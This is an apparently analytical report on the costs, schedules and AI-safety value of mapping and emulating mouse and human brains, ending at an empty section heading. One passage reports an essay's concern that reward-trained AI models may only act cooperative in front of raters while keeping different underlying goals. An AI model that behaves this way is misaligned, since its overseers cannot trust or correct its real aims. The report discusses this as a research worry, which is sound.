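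An FRO that builds a tool costs about as much as the observatory. Payne's 2024 roadmap gives no budget for E11 Bio but names 16 team members besides Payne. Convergent Research's *Scientist, Tissue & Imaging Quality* (2026) advertises a job there at $96,000 to $144,000 a year, which is consistent with $150,000 per employee including benefits and overheads. At that rate, 17 people cost about $2.6 million a year, or $13 million over five years. If equipment, laboratory space, antibodies and computing add another 50%, the total is about $20 million. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Hearst Foundations, James Fickel and the Riley & Susan Bechtel Foundation as supporters.

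So far E11 Bio has produced its barcoding method and a mapped volume of 0.01 cubic millimetres. Payne planned to increase both the imaged volume and the diversity of barcodes about tenfold every year, and to reach a whole mouse brain by the end of 2029. A mouse brain is 50,000 times larger than the mapped volume, which is almost five tenfold increases. Starting from the 2025 result, E11 Bio would reach a whole mouse brain in 2030 if it achieved a tenfold increase every year.

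A $20 million gift could develop a method and show that it works on several cubic millimetres, but a whole brain would need much more. At LICONN's speed, one confocal microscope would take about eight years to scan 10 cubic millimetres, so eight microscopes could do it in a year. Scanning 100 cubic millimetres in a year would take 78 microscopes, costing $16 to $39 million in total.

Open Philanthropy, a US foundation, supported expansion-based mapping at MIT about a decade ago. In *What is the value of a scalable, accessible, molecularly annotated connectomics technology?*, Marblestone, Dudley and Boyden proposed swelling tissue more than 20-fold, labelling neurons in many colours and giving each one a molecular barcode, so that ordinary light microscopes could read the wiring. They wanted to make maps cheap enough for many laboratories, because a single connectome can't show how wiring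 varies with genes, disease or experience.

They also described a test of whether a map is enough to build a working model. Researchers would record an animal's brain activity for seconds or minutes, map the same brain, including its ion channels and receptors, build a model from the map alone, and check its predictions against the recording. They expected early models to reproduce only some of the activity, and hoped to learn from the failures what else needed mapping.

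E11 Bio later combined expansion with barcodes in much the way they had proposed, and Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT collaborated on it. The idea took about ten years to yield a barcoded volume the size of a grain of sand. The best published tracing of unlabelled neurons in expanded tissue came from the Austrian group. A donor who pays one laboratory for a tool should expect a long wait, and a different laboratory may build it first.

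The table lists other purchases in this range. The first price covers three researchers for a year, and the FRO's price is the estimate above.

| Purchase | Approximate price | Basis of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Adding errors to the fly map to see which ones a model tolerates | $0.5 million | Salaries |
| Expansion connectome of an insect with up to a million neurons | $1 million | Schons's forecast |
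| Labelling about 100 molecules in neural tissue | $1 million or more | MxSchons's forecast |
| Swelling more than a cubic millimetre 16-fold | $4.3 million | NIH award |
| Shared electron microscopy facility | $19 million | NSF grant |
| Tool-building FRO for five years | about $20 million | E11 Bio's staff and salaries |

The cheapest item may be the best value, because proofreading is the largest uncertainty in every mouse budget. A finding that proofreaders could leave even a tenth of the errors uncorrected could save tens of millions of dollars or more on a single brain.

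### About $100 million to $150 million

Marblestone and Payne's plan for a Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative is the most specific proposal at this price. They want the NSF to support an FRO that would map five small-mammal brains in five years, and they ask Congress to add $30 million a year to the agency's budget to pay for it. The brains would come from a male and a female laboratory mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose the animals for their different social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. Comparing the maps might show which circuits make mammals sociable.

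| Year | Milestones in the proposal |
|---|---|
| 1 | Install microscopes, validate tissue preparation, release a pilot scan of 10 cubic millimetres |
| 2 | Finish a segmented male mouse connectome, marked with cell types and major transmitters |
| 3 | Label the reward circuits and release an online viewer |
| 4 | Add three further species and hold a public event to search the maps for shared circuits |
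| 5 | Finalise the data and open the facility to outside users who cover its costs |

This schedule sets aside no year for the female mouse. The pilot would be a thousand times larger than E11 Bio's barcoded sample and about as large as the volume that Harvard's EM project has five years to map. In the second year, the team would have to scan 50 times as much tissue as in the pilot.

The budget is $100 million for running costs (staff, materials, computing and data) and $50 million for equipment. If Congress paid $30 million a year, the first year's money would not cover the equipment the team has to install that year. By the end of the second year, the project would have received $60 million, which would leave $10 million after equipment for two years of running costs averaging $20 million a year. The project would need about $90 million by then to finish the male mouse.

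A donor could solve this problem by paying for the equipment at the start and leaving the running costs to the government. The gift would be a third of the total budget, but it would help the project more than that share suggests, because the rest of the work can't start until the microscopes are in place.

### Does $30 million a brain follow?

Marblestone and Payne write that a connectome could soon cost about $30 million, and that a second or third would cost less. They budget $150 million for five brains, an average of $30 million each. One of the five, a tree shrew's, weighs around three grams, about six times as much as a mouse's, and the other four are all fairly close to a mouse's in weight. Together the five contain roughly as much tissue as ten mouse brains, so the plan allows only about $15 million for each mouse-sized volume.

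One full-resolution scan of a mouse brain would take about 124 microscope-years on SIFT light-sheet microscopes, assuming they work on gel swollen 24-fold. Adding 18 rounds of barcode staining, imaged with voxels twice as wide in each direction, would raise the total to about 400 microscope-years.

| Tissue to scan | Scope-years | Microscopes needed | Price at $104,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male mouse, in year 2 | 400 | 400 | $42 million |
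| All five brains, over years 2 to 5 | 4,000 | 1,000 | $105 million |
| Four brains without the tree shrew, over years 2 to 5 | 1,700 | 410 | $43 million |

Microscopes for the male mouse brain alone would use most of the $50 million equipment budget, which also has to cover robots and storage. Microscopes for all five brains would cost twice that budget. Without the tree shrew, they would barely fit within it. Faster microscopes or coarser barcode images could lower all three figures. At LICONN's demonstrated speed instead of SIFT's, the figures would be about three times higher, and each microscope would also cost more.

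The protein scan and the barcode rounds for one mouse would produce about 670 petabytes of images at one byte per voxel. Storing them in the cloud would cost about $13 million a month, which would use up the $100 million in less than eight months. The project would have to compress the images as they arrived, or keep them on its own disks at a cost of about $7 million for one copy.

Whether the price is possible depends on proofreading. Even with PATHFINDER, correcting a single mouse brain would probably cost $260 to $780 million, several times the running costs for all five. The second-year milestone is a "fully segmented" connectome. Segmentation comes before proofreading, so Marblestone and Payne may mean a map that still contains many errors. Such a map could show which regions and cell types connect to one another, which might be enough to compare reward circuits between species, but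 it would be a weak basis for an emulation.

Thirty million dollars a brain is therefore a reasonable target for roughly traced maps of mouse-sized brains, if the barcodes work and the microscopes run much faster than LICONN's. Nobody could buy a finished connectome at that price today. With $150 million, a donor would more realistically get one mouse brain scanned and roughly traced, and perhaps a vole brain for comparison.

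The safest way to fund the plan is in stages. A year of operations and the microscopes for the 10-cubic-millimetre pilot would cost roughly $21 to $33 million, depending on the microscopes' speed. The pilot would measure errors per neuron, and so the cost of proofreading, in a thousand times more tissue than E11 Bio has mapped. If the result were poor, the donor would still have most of the $150 million.

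No funder appears to have adopted the initiative by early October 2026. The White House has come closest. The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for 'moonshot infrastructure' for connectomics* describes a July 2026 report that recommends a joint effort by industry and universities, modeled on the Human Genome Project, to map the connections in mammalian brains, but the recommendation commits no money.

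Federal policy is nonetheless moving toward the form that Marblestone and Payne want. According to the Atlantic Council, the administration plans to make FROs and other independent institutes regular recipients of the mid-sized grants that used to go to universities. Large research agencies had 90 days from late July to submit plans for doing so. The new policy also requires grant recipients to share costs with a private funder or a state or local government. If agencies apply that rule to a connectome project, a private gift could bring in federal money that the project would not otherwise get. But the proposal to cut the NSF's budget by more than half makes an extra $30 million a year from that agency much less likely.

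### $1 billion

A donor with $1 billion could pay for EM imaging of two to five mouse brains at $200 to $500 million each, but the images would be untraced. Adding segmentation at $80 million per brain reduces the number to one to three. Proofreading with PATHFINDER brings the total for a single brain to between $0.5 and $1.4 billion, so $1 billion would probably buy one good-quality EM connectome, with little left over. At Wellcome's original prices, $1 billion would pay for only 5 to 14% of the proofreading.

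Several scanned brains would still have some use, because later software could trace the old images far more cheaply. But that is also a reason to delay the scanning, unless the donor needs the images by a particular date.

A mixed program would use the money better. The one in the table below includes two items from Schons's budget for a mouse emulation, the connectome and the studies on predicting activity. It also includes a fly or fish emulation, to test whether the whole approach works in a much smaller brain, and a first campaign on the update rules.

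| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fly or larval fish emulation | $200–300 million |
| First mouse connectome, by the cheapest method that works | $200–300 million |
| Studies on predicting activity from scans | $50–100 million |
| A million measurements of the update rules | $100 million |
| Reserve | $200–450 million |
| **Total** | **$1 billion** |

The reserve is mostly for proofreading. If software traces the mouse brain with little human help, the donor could spend the reserve on more recordings, or on several more mouse brains at $50 to $75 million each. If the project has to proofread at the speed PATHFINDER now allows, the reserve would cover the low end of the estimated $260 to $780 million but fall far short of the high end.

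Even $1 billion would not buy a recording of every neuron in a living mouse's brain, because microscopes can't reach most of it. It would not buy a complete set of update rules either if they need 10 million measurements or more, because the measurements alone could cost $0.5 to $1 billion. For a human brain, $1 billion is the low end of the most optimistic estimate for imaging, which excludes storage, proofreading and modelling.

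Skilled staff would also be scarce. If the donor spent $200 million a year and half of it went on salaries, the program would employ about 670 people at $150,000 each. Fewer than 500 people in the world now work directly on brain emulation. Most of the staff would have to come from neighbouring fields and learn on the job, or from laboratories that already work on connectomes. Hiring from those laboratories would slow the work that other funders are paying for.

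The NIH's plans also reduce what a gift of this size would add. Schons expects the agency's BRAIN CONNECTS program to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033, though budget cuts could delay that. If the program stays on course, a donor who pays for the first mouse connectome mainly gets it earlier. BRAIN CONNECTS pays for maps of connections, which largely excludes the fly or fish emulation and the experiments on update rules, so other funders are least likely to cover those parts of the $1 billion.

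## How far money could shorten the schedule

A donor who pays for a map that the NIH would eventually fund is mostly paying to get it sooner. Money saves time only on work that many machines or people can share. It can speed up scanning, because 20 microscopes can scan 20 pieces of a brain at once, but hiring more chemists doesn't make a gel set faster.

### Waiting time and machine time

The table sorts the main steps. The times for swelling, cell culture and animal tests come from the 2026 online estimate, and those for scanning and proofreading come from the mouse budgets.

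| Step | Time | What more money does |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons fill with barcode proteins in a living mouse | at least 3 weeks | nothing |
| Swelling and softening a block of tissue | 4–5 days | more blocks at once, none of them faster |
| 11 to 18 rounds of barcode staining | about a day each | nothing, unless each round covers more tags |
| Scanning a mouse brain | 200–1,270 scope-years | saves time almost in proportion |
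| Proofreading with PATHFINDER | 3,700 person-years | saves time in proportion, if trained people exist |
| Growing cultured neurons | 1–3 months per batch | more neurons per batch |
| Testing a mouse emulation before a human scan | 2–4 months | several mice at once, but each redesign waits for results |

The number of staining rounds is uncertain because E11 Bio's team describes its pilot experiment in two ways. Park and colleagues count 12 rounds of imaging, while Payne and colleagues count seven rounds of staining with up to six targets each. Scaling to 30 tags gives 18 rounds on the first count and 11 on the second. A day per round is an assumption. The online estimate allows about four hours for the antibodies to soak in, after which technicians have to photograph the tissue and strip the antibodies off.

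These waits add up to about six weeks for one barcoded brain, so two months is a fair allowance. The time for a whole scan is then:

total time = waiting time + (scope-years of imaging ÷ number of microscopes)

The next table shows this calculation for three kinds of microscope. Brains imaged with TEMs need heavy-metal staining and resin instead of barcodes, and this preparation is assumed to take the same two months.

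| Microscope | Scope-years | 1 microscope | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam-deflection TEM, no barcodes | 200 | 200 years | 20 years | 2.2 years | 4 months |
| SIFT light sheet, 18 barcode rounds | 400 | 400 years | 40 years | 4.2 years | 7 months |
| LICONN's demonstrated speed, 18 barcode rounds | 1,270 | 1,270 years | 127 years | 13 years | 1.4 years |

With up to 100 microscopes, the chemistry adds little to the schedule, so ten times the equipment cuts the time almost tenfold. With TEMs, waiting for the chemistry takes up half the total time only at about 1,200 machines. A donor could save time quite cheaply at first. Going from 40 TEMs to 100 would cost $30 million more and finish the scan three years sooner, or $10 million for each year saved. Running costs would stay about the same, because the total microscope time does not change. Going from 1,000 TEMs to 2,000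 would cost $500 million and save about five weeks.

A faster scan would also require faster slicing and data handling. Slicing a mouse brain takes one automated machine 8.6 years, so a two-year scan needs at least five. With 4 × 4 × 40 nanometre voxels, the scan would produce about a petabyte of images a day, 20 times the rate of the Harvard-led project on the hippocampus.

Developing the method is much harder to speed up. Each test of a new barcode recipe takes about two months, because the virus has to work in a live mouse before anyone can swell, stain and photograph the tissue. A team can therefore run only about six tests in a row each year. More money lets it test several recipes at once, which helps if one of them happens to work, but the team still has to wait about two months before it can use the results in the next round.

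### E11 Bio's schedule so far

In a roadmap published in December 2024, Payne called for tenfold growth every year and a mouse connectome within five years. The table applies that growth rate to each year, starting from the pilot experiment.

| Date | Volume on schedule (mm³) | Barcode combinations on schedule | Tags needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0.01 | 262,000 | 18 |
| December 2025 | 0.1 | 2.6 million | 22 |
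| December 2026 | 1 | 26 million | 25 |
| December 2027 | 10 | 260 million | 28 |
| December 2028 | 100 | 2.6 billion | 32 |
| December 2029 | 1,000 (a mouse brain is 500) | 26 billion | 35 |

The published results have not grown. Payne promised a preprint for early 2025 and then a series of larger datasets. The preprint appeared in late September 2025 and described 0.01 cubic millimetres and 18 tags, the same number he had shown in December 2024. As of May 2026, E11 Bio listed no blog post newer than October 2025. In August 2026, its *PRISM Technology* page still offered only the 2025 preprint and its data.

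E11 Bio may have larger volumes that it has not released, and its hundredfold target is not due until December 2026. But if its largest volume is still 0.01 cubic millimetres then, it will have to increase that volume 37-fold every year for three years to reach a mouse brain on time, which seems very unlikely.

A shortage of microscopes probably does not explain the delay. Even at LICONN's speed, imaging one cubic millimetre with 18 barcode rounds would take one microscope only about 2.5 years, so three confocal microscopes, costing $0.6 to $1.5 million in total, could finish it in a year. Payne did ask for partners who could add imaging capacity, but chemistry, software and staff time are more likely causes. The team may also have preferred to improve the barcodes first.

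E11 Bio's public statements have become more cautious. In October 2025, Payne and colleagues listed next steps, including combining the barcodes with a stain for all cells and using AI protein design to double the number of tags, but gave no dates for them. That month, an E11 Bio scientist co-wrote a post for AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, that describes a mouse connectome as "still decades away", much longer than five years. The phrase may refer to conventional methods, since the post goes on to present E11 Bio's barcodes as a way to reduce proofreading.

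Marblestone and Payne's August 2025 IFP essay sets an even faster schedule, with a segmented mouse connectome due after two years. It allows one year to get from 10 cubic millimetres to a whole mouse, compared with two years in E11 Bio's roadmap.

More money explains only some of the difference. Imaging takes 400 scope-years, so a one-year scan that includes two months of waiting needs 480 SIFT microscopes, which would use up the whole $50 million equipment budget. The first year is the larger problem, because the team would have to install its equipment and increase the barcoded volume a thousandfold, with time for only about six tests in a row. If one slab in 20 failed for a reason that appeared only at that scale, the fix could easily take most of the second year. Two years is unrealistic at any budget for a method that has yet to reach one cubic millimetre. Wellcome's 10 to 15 years is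 a safer guide for a conventional project.

### People and software

Technician time is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. Cutting a mouse brain into pieces one millimetre square and 50 micrometres thick produces 10,000 pieces. The online estimate allows about 1.5 hours of hands-on work to prepare and mount a block, plus a quarter of an hour for each extra staining round. Applying those figures to every piece, with 18 rounds, gives 60,000 hours, or 30 person-years. Larger pieces would reduce the total.

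Few scientists know why a stain fails or a gel tears. Zanichelli and colleagues think the field is so small that one person's arrival or departure can change its direction. Marblestone and Payne also describe a chronic shortage of the skills involved, such as using AI to analyze biological data at large scale. They expect their project to train graduate students, but the students would only become useful towards the end of a five-year program. Until then, the experts training them would have less time for their own experiments.

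According to the online estimate, the field could not absorb $1 billion quickly, and extra money would be almost useless if advanced AI is less than five years away. This is too pessimistic about equipment, since a laboratory that already runs 10 microscopes can probably run 20 without many more experts. It seems right about new laboratories and about the update rules, which hardly anyone now studies on the necessary scale.

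AI already does much of the tracing. International Business Times Australia reports that the reconstruction of the male fruit fly's brain depended almost entirely on AI. The project still took about four years, partly because people had to prepare and image the tissue and check the results.

AI is less advanced at planning experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the online estimate's appendices, including the laboratory plan for scanning a human brain. The plan is a useful checklist of steps, but it gets the size of the swollen blocks and the imaging time badly wrong. Newer models may avoid such mistakes. An AI system could also reduce the number of experiments by choosing the most informative ones, but it would not make neurons mature faster. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but he doubts the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another.

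### The estimate of months saved

Only the online estimate gives a figure for how much a gift would change the date of a human emulation. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, will arrive before human emulation. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s.

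Other expert forecasters, in the collection *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), also expect brain emulations to come in the distant future or after AGI, if at all. They cite the limits of scanning and computing, and one respondent points to the Human Brain Project, a European program that ran from 2013 to 2023 and, in that respondent's view, fell short of its ambitious goals. They also think AI could speed up emulation.

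If AGI arrived first, it could trace neurons and design experiments at almost no cost, but the physical work would remain. The author estimates how long each step would take.

| Step after AGI arrives | Time |
|---|---|
| Experiments on cultured neurons, in two to four batches | 3–12 months |
| Scanning, emulating and testing at least one mouse | 2–4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months |
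| **Sum of the three** | **7–20 months** |

The steps come mostly one after another, because the mouse test requires the update rules and nobody would want to scan a human brain before the mouse test had worked. The author estimates that the steps would take about six months in total if everything succeeded on the first try with about $10 billion of equipment, but thinks more than a year is more likely. A cautious project might also test a monkey before scanning a human, which would take longer.

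Money given before AGI can shorten only this final stretch. The author argues that the effect would be small, because a later AI system would redo most of the early work better. The table gives the author's guesses for a gift of $100 million.

| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation before then | Gift's share of the total | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
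| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The last column is the share multiplied by the field's saving. The gift saves about 0.2 to 0.3 months, or six to nine days, in the first three rows, and about three days if AGI is 20 years away. The saving changes little whether AGI is three or ten years away, because a longer wait gives the field more time to produce something useful but makes the gift a smaller part of the field.

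The fifth column depends entirely on the fourth, which no data support. The spending figures are also guesses, and probably low. BRAIN CONNECTS, the NSF observatory and Astera's neuroscience program together spend about $94 million a year. If all of that counted, the gift would make up about 18% of total spending over five years instead of 30%, and would save 0.18 months.

Multiplying by the gift's share also assumes that the last dollar achieves as much as the first. If the months saved grew with the square root of total spending, the gift would save about 0.15 months in each of the first three rows. The author allows for diminishing returns when comparing gifts of different sizes, estimating that $10 million would save 0.15 months and $1 billion would save 0.5 months. But the $10 million figure is three to five times what the table's method would give in the first three rows.

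A different calculation gives a similar answer. A gift of $100 million would pay for about a million measurements of the update rules. If those measurements let the later project skip one batch of cultured neurons, they would save one to three months. An expected saving of 0.3 months therefore corresponds to a 10 to 30% chance of skipping the batch, which seems reasonable for a program nobody has tried. At a 50% chance, the expected saving would be 0.5 to 1.5 months.

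The estimate is weakest on manufacturing. Its author assumes that factories can build the microscopes while the neurons grow, so preparing for production early would save no time. Manufacturers now make a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds a year. If a human scan has to finish in three months and the chemistry takes one of those months, the project needs about 96,000 microscopes at the speeds the author hopes for, and more if they are slower. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $17 to $24 billion, well over the $10 billion in the estimate.

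Building the microscopes could easily take longer than three months of cell culture, even with AI running the factories. In that case, a fast microscope that engineers had already designed, tested and arranged to mass-produce might save several months. Funding that work early would then be a better use of money than the estimate suggests, and it would also help with mouse brains.

### Speeding up a mouse map instead

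In the online estimate, an early mouse map saves no time on a human emulation, because a later project could scan a mouse while its neurons were growing. According to the same estimate, an early map would help only if it recorded the right molecules, and nobody will know which ones matter until the update rules are clearer.

For a donor who wants the mouse map itself, the same money could save years instead of days. Suppose the NIH has the infrastructure ready in 2033 and pays for 40 TEMs, so that the scan would finish in 2038. A donor who paid $30 million for 60 more could bring that forward to 2035, provided the NIH project goes ahead and the extra machines arrive before the scan starts.

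Proofreading might then delay the finished map. At PATHFINDER's speed, it would take 740 people five years or 1,850 people two years. Both options would cost the same, apart from training, but the larger group would be hard to find. If the extra microscopes finished the scan in 2035 and only 740 proofreaders were available, the map would be complete in 2040, or sooner if proofreading started during the scan.

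A donor who expects advanced AI within about ten years should spend early money on tissue preparation, microscopes and scanning, and little on proofreading. Once an AI system was good enough, it could trace stored images within weeks, but any scan that had not been started would still take years.

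## Whether cheap scanning changes the case for a safety-motivated donor

A $100 million gift would probably bring a human emulation forward by days, or a map of a mouse brain by years. The effect on AI safety depends on how people would use the results. Some advocates want emulated people, whom they expect to be easier to trust than AI systems. Others want maps of the circuits that give mammals their drives and social feelings, to help give AI systems better motives. These maps would not require a human emulation, and cheaper scanning would speed up the mapping much more than the emulation.

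### Emulated people as trusted minds

AI safety researchers usually hope to slow AI progress or make safety research more productive. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a written dialogue about an idea of the computer scientist David Dalrymple (known as davidad), raises the further option of emulating the researchers and running them faster. The dialogue's organiser compares this to OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment scientist, but thinks an emulated human might offer a better guarantee of good values than a language model. More ambitious versions would gradually make an emulated person more intelligent, or let an AI system study an emulation to learn what humans value.

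The 2026 online estimate casts doubt on all of these uses. Running an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of thought at one to five times human speed, compared with about $200 for a senior specialist. By the same estimate, 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only about 20 emulations. If each ran at five times human speed and worked 16 of every 24 hours, the 20 would do as much work as 280 people working 40-hour weeks. Hiring 280 specialists would cost about $110 million a year, while running the emulations would cost about $7 billion.

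The extra cost makes sense only if particular people are irreplaceable or if speed matters more than the number of people working. Speed might matter during a crisis, since one emulated mind could do five years of connected thinking in a year, which hiring more people can't achieve.

A smaller neural network trained to imitate the emulation might be much cheaper to run. The author thinks such a network could imitate the next few seconds of a person's behaviour but is far less confident about months or years. Producing the training data might also require running an emulated person through years of experience, which is a serious moral problem.

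The argument about trust is harder to settle. Supporters say that an emulation starts with human motives, so people know roughly what to expect. But an emulation built with slightly wrong update rules might behave like someone who is drunk or mentally ill. Even a perfect copy would face circumstances that no human has faced. It would know that the scan had destroyed its original brain, and it might have great power. Engineers can also inspect and test a language model far more thoroughly than they can a person.

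Using an emulation only to study human values avoids some of these problems, since it could run slowly and there might be only one. The author replies that language models already contain a detailed picture of human values, and that researchers can interview living people. This seems right for the values people hold now, but less convincing for what they would conclude after decades of reflection. Surveys can't measure those conclusions, though it is also hardest to emulate someone accurately over such a long period.

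### How the 2026 estimate reaches 0.3 basis points

The author thinks emulations would matter for the arrival of advanced AI only if governments recognised the danger and halted AI development, and the emulations were ready before the halt broke down. Without a halt, ordinary AI systems would be far ahead by the time the first emulation ran.

The calculation measures results in basis points of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. For a gift of $100 million, the steps are:

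1. There is a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people offer a safety benefit that nobody could get more cheaply.
2. If they are, there is a 10% chance that world politics allows a halt. Together these give a 1% chance of a world in which emulations matter.
3. In that world, having emulations before the halt ends removes 1,000 basis points of existential risk, or 10 percentage points.
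4. The gift brings emulations forward by 0.3 months, which raises the chance that they arrive in time by 0.3 percentage points.

A $100 million gift has about a three in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe (0.01 × 1,000 × 0.003 = 0.03 basis points), or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars.

The fourth step relies on a simple model of how a halt ends. Suppose the halt has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulations take *T* months to build, and the gift saves Δ months. The gift makes a difference only if the halt would have survived almost until the emulations were ready and then collapsed during the months saved. The probability of that is approximately:

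*h*Δ × e<sup>−*hT*</sup>

The first part is the chance of a collapse during the months saved, and the second is the chance that the halt lasts that long. The extra months are unlikely to matter if *h* is high, because the halt has probably already collapsed, or if *h* is low, because it would probably have lasted anyway. The probability is highest when *h* = 1/*T*, meaning the halt is expected to last as long as the build. The second part is then 1/e, or about 37%, and the whole expression becomes Δ/(e*T*). With 0.3 months saved and a 12-month build, this gives 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%.

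The author lowers this to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. The formula can check that adjustment.

| Expected length of the halt | Gain from arriving 0.3 months sooner | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.18% | 0.18 |
| 1 year | 0.92% | 0.92 |
| 3 years | 0.60% | 0.60 |
| 10 years | 0.23% | 0.23 |
| 20 years | 0.12% | 0.12 |

The formula gives more than 0.3% for any halt expected to last between about four months and seven years. The adjustment is therefore somewhat conservative, but even perfect timing would only triple the result.

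The author also scores a $10 million gift at 1.5 basis points per billion dollars and a $1 billion gift at 0.05. He suggests that the $10 million gift might be worth making and the $1 billion gift is not. However, the $10 million gift's score depends on the gift saving 0.15 months. The method used for the $100 million gift gives only 0.03 to 0.05 months, which lowers the score to between 0.3 and 0.5. Small gifts then look about as good as medium-sized ones.

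### Which inputs matter

The next table changes one input at a time by a factor of ten. It assumes an expected halt of about seven years, because the formula then gives the author's 0.3%.

| Input | Value used | Score with a tenth of the value | Score with ten times the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that emulations are useful | 10% | 0.03 | 3 |
| Chance of a halt | 10% | 0.03 | 3 |
| Risk removed if they arrive in time | 1,000 basis points | 0.03 | 3 |
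| Months saved by the gift | 0.3 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Time to build an emulation | 12 months | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Expected length of the halt | 7 years | 0.87 | 0.03 |

The first four inputs are multiplied together, so it is more useful to ask how far each could realistically move. To rise tenfold, each of the two probabilities would have to reach 100%, and the risk removed would have to reach 100 percentage points, which is possible only if catastrophe is otherwise certain. All three could easily be ten times lower, and the author calls the figure of 1,000 basis points for the risk removed generous.

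The number of months saved is the only input that could rise much, and the only one a donor can directly influence. The build time makes little difference as long as it is much shorter than the halt.

People also disagree widely about the two probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that emulations are useful and a 30% chance of a halt would get 15 times the author's score, or 4.5 basis points per billion dollars. A sceptic who puts both at 3% would get less than a tenth of the author's score. These disagreements affect the result more than most of the engineering questions in the scanning budgets.

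### Where the price of scanning enters

The price of scanning doesn't appear in the calculation. It could affect the result through the months saved, but the author assumes that AGI already exists and that experiments on the update rules take the longest, so the score would stay at 0.3 even if scanning became ten times cheaper.

The main exception is a shortage of microscopes, which a fast design ready for mass production could relieve. A 10% chance of saving three months would add 0.3 months to the expected saving and double the score to 0.6. But this benefit depends on having a faster microscope ready early, which a low price for scanning one mouse brain doesn't guarantee.

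Cheap scanning would also make it more likely that somebody pays for a human emulation once a halt is in place. At $40,000 an hour, one emulation costs about $350 million a year to run. Cutting the cost of a scan from $4 billion to $400 million would save enough to run one emulation for about ten years. That saving matters a lot to a project that wants one emulated person for a few months, but less to one that wants hundreds of copies, because they can all come from the same scan.

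The price of scanning matters most if the halt begins before AGI exists. AI could not then take over the tracing and experiment design, so a human emulation would take decades instead of a year. In the best case, the formula depends only on the share of the build time that a gift removes, which is 2.5% in the author's example (0.3 months out of 12). To remove the same share of a 20-year program, a gift would have to save six months.

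A gift of $100 million would be 0.5% of a $20 billion program, and if it saved time in proportion, it would save about five weeks. The best-case gain would then be 0.18%, a fifth of the 0.92% in the author's example. Early money could do better if it removed a bottleneck such as proofreading. Cheap scanning would also lower the cost of the whole program, so each dollar would buy a larger share of it. The author's estimate leaves this out, so it probably understates the value of cheap scanning for people who expect an early halt.

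### Maps of reward and social circuits

Developers train language models partly with reward signals, such as people's ratings of their answers. In their essay for IFP, Marblestone and Payne warn that this shapes how a model behaves in front of its raters but may leave its underlying goals unchanged. They compare such a model to a sociopath who can pretend to be cooperative without caring about anyone.

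Mammals also learn from reward, but their reward signals come from several structures deep in the brain. These signals can compete, and they push animals toward bonding, parenting and play. Nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. The best samples come from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and leave out these deeper structures. Marblestone and Payne hope that a set of complete maps would give AI developers a reference design for stable motives.

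According to a 2023 online argument, a map might help with motives in particular. On this view, the cortex and a few other regions run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the circuits that determine what the animal finds rewarding. These deeper regions may have a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and specialists work out the function of about ten a year. At that pace, 2,000 groups would take 200 years. Whole-brain maps could show researchers which groups to study first, though they would not replace this work.

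There is little evidence that such maps would improve AI systems. Marblestone and Payne cite no experiment in which knowledge of a reward circuit made an AI system behave better. The strongest evidence is medical. They note that the GLP-1 drugs used against obesity already target the hypothalamus, which shows that acting on these circuits can change what an animal or person wants. But changing a motive with a drug is much easier than copying its mechanism into software.

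There are other reasons for doubt. A map doesn't label the neurons responsible for compassion, so scientists would still have to develop theories and test them in living animals. Human social drives may also differ from those of mice, voles or even chimpanzees. The argument also assumes that advanced AI will learn from reward in roughly the way animals do. It was made in 2023 in the expectation that language models would stop improving before they could transform the world. If systems built on language models reach AGI instead, brain circuits may be less relevant to their design.

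The price of scanning affects this plan directly. Suppose success means finding a design for AI motives that developers adopt, and that this reduces existential risk by 100 basis points. The table shows how likely success would have to be for a map to reduce existential risk by an expected one basis point per billion dollars.

| Cost of a finished map | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% |
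| $300 million | 0.3% |
| $100 million | 0.1% |
| $30 million | 0.03% |

A map that cost a tenth as much would need only a tenth of the chance of success to justify its cost. But cheaper scanning would not make the map cheaper to interpret. If a $300 million map needed $100 million of further experiments, a tenfold cut in the cost of the map would reduce the total only about threefold, from $400 million to $130 million.

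Cheaper maps would also let researchers compare species, which Marblestone and Payne consider essential. An electron microscopy map would cost $0.5 to $1.2 billion, so only the largest donors could pay for even one comparison. At a tenth of that price, $150 million would pay for maps of one to three brains.

A lower price would also make it easier for governments to pay for the maps. Marblestone and Payne argue that the same maps would help research on autism, schizophrenia and depression, which gives health funders a reason to pay for them. Schons also presents emulation largely as a way to study disease and consciousness. The more people want the maps for reasons other than safety, the more a safety donor's effect is limited to getting them made sooner.

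A donor could also save money by scanning less tissue. If the hypothalamus, brainstem and connected reward areas made up a fifth of a mouse brain, mapping them with electron microscopes and PATHFINDER would cost roughly $100 to $240 million instead of $0.5 to $1.2 billion. Scanning only these regions would cut off long fibres to and from the rest of the brain, so researchers would lose some of the inputs that carry information to these circuits. But it would reduce the cost almost as much as the hoped-for barcodes, without new chemistry.

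### The case that the research does harm

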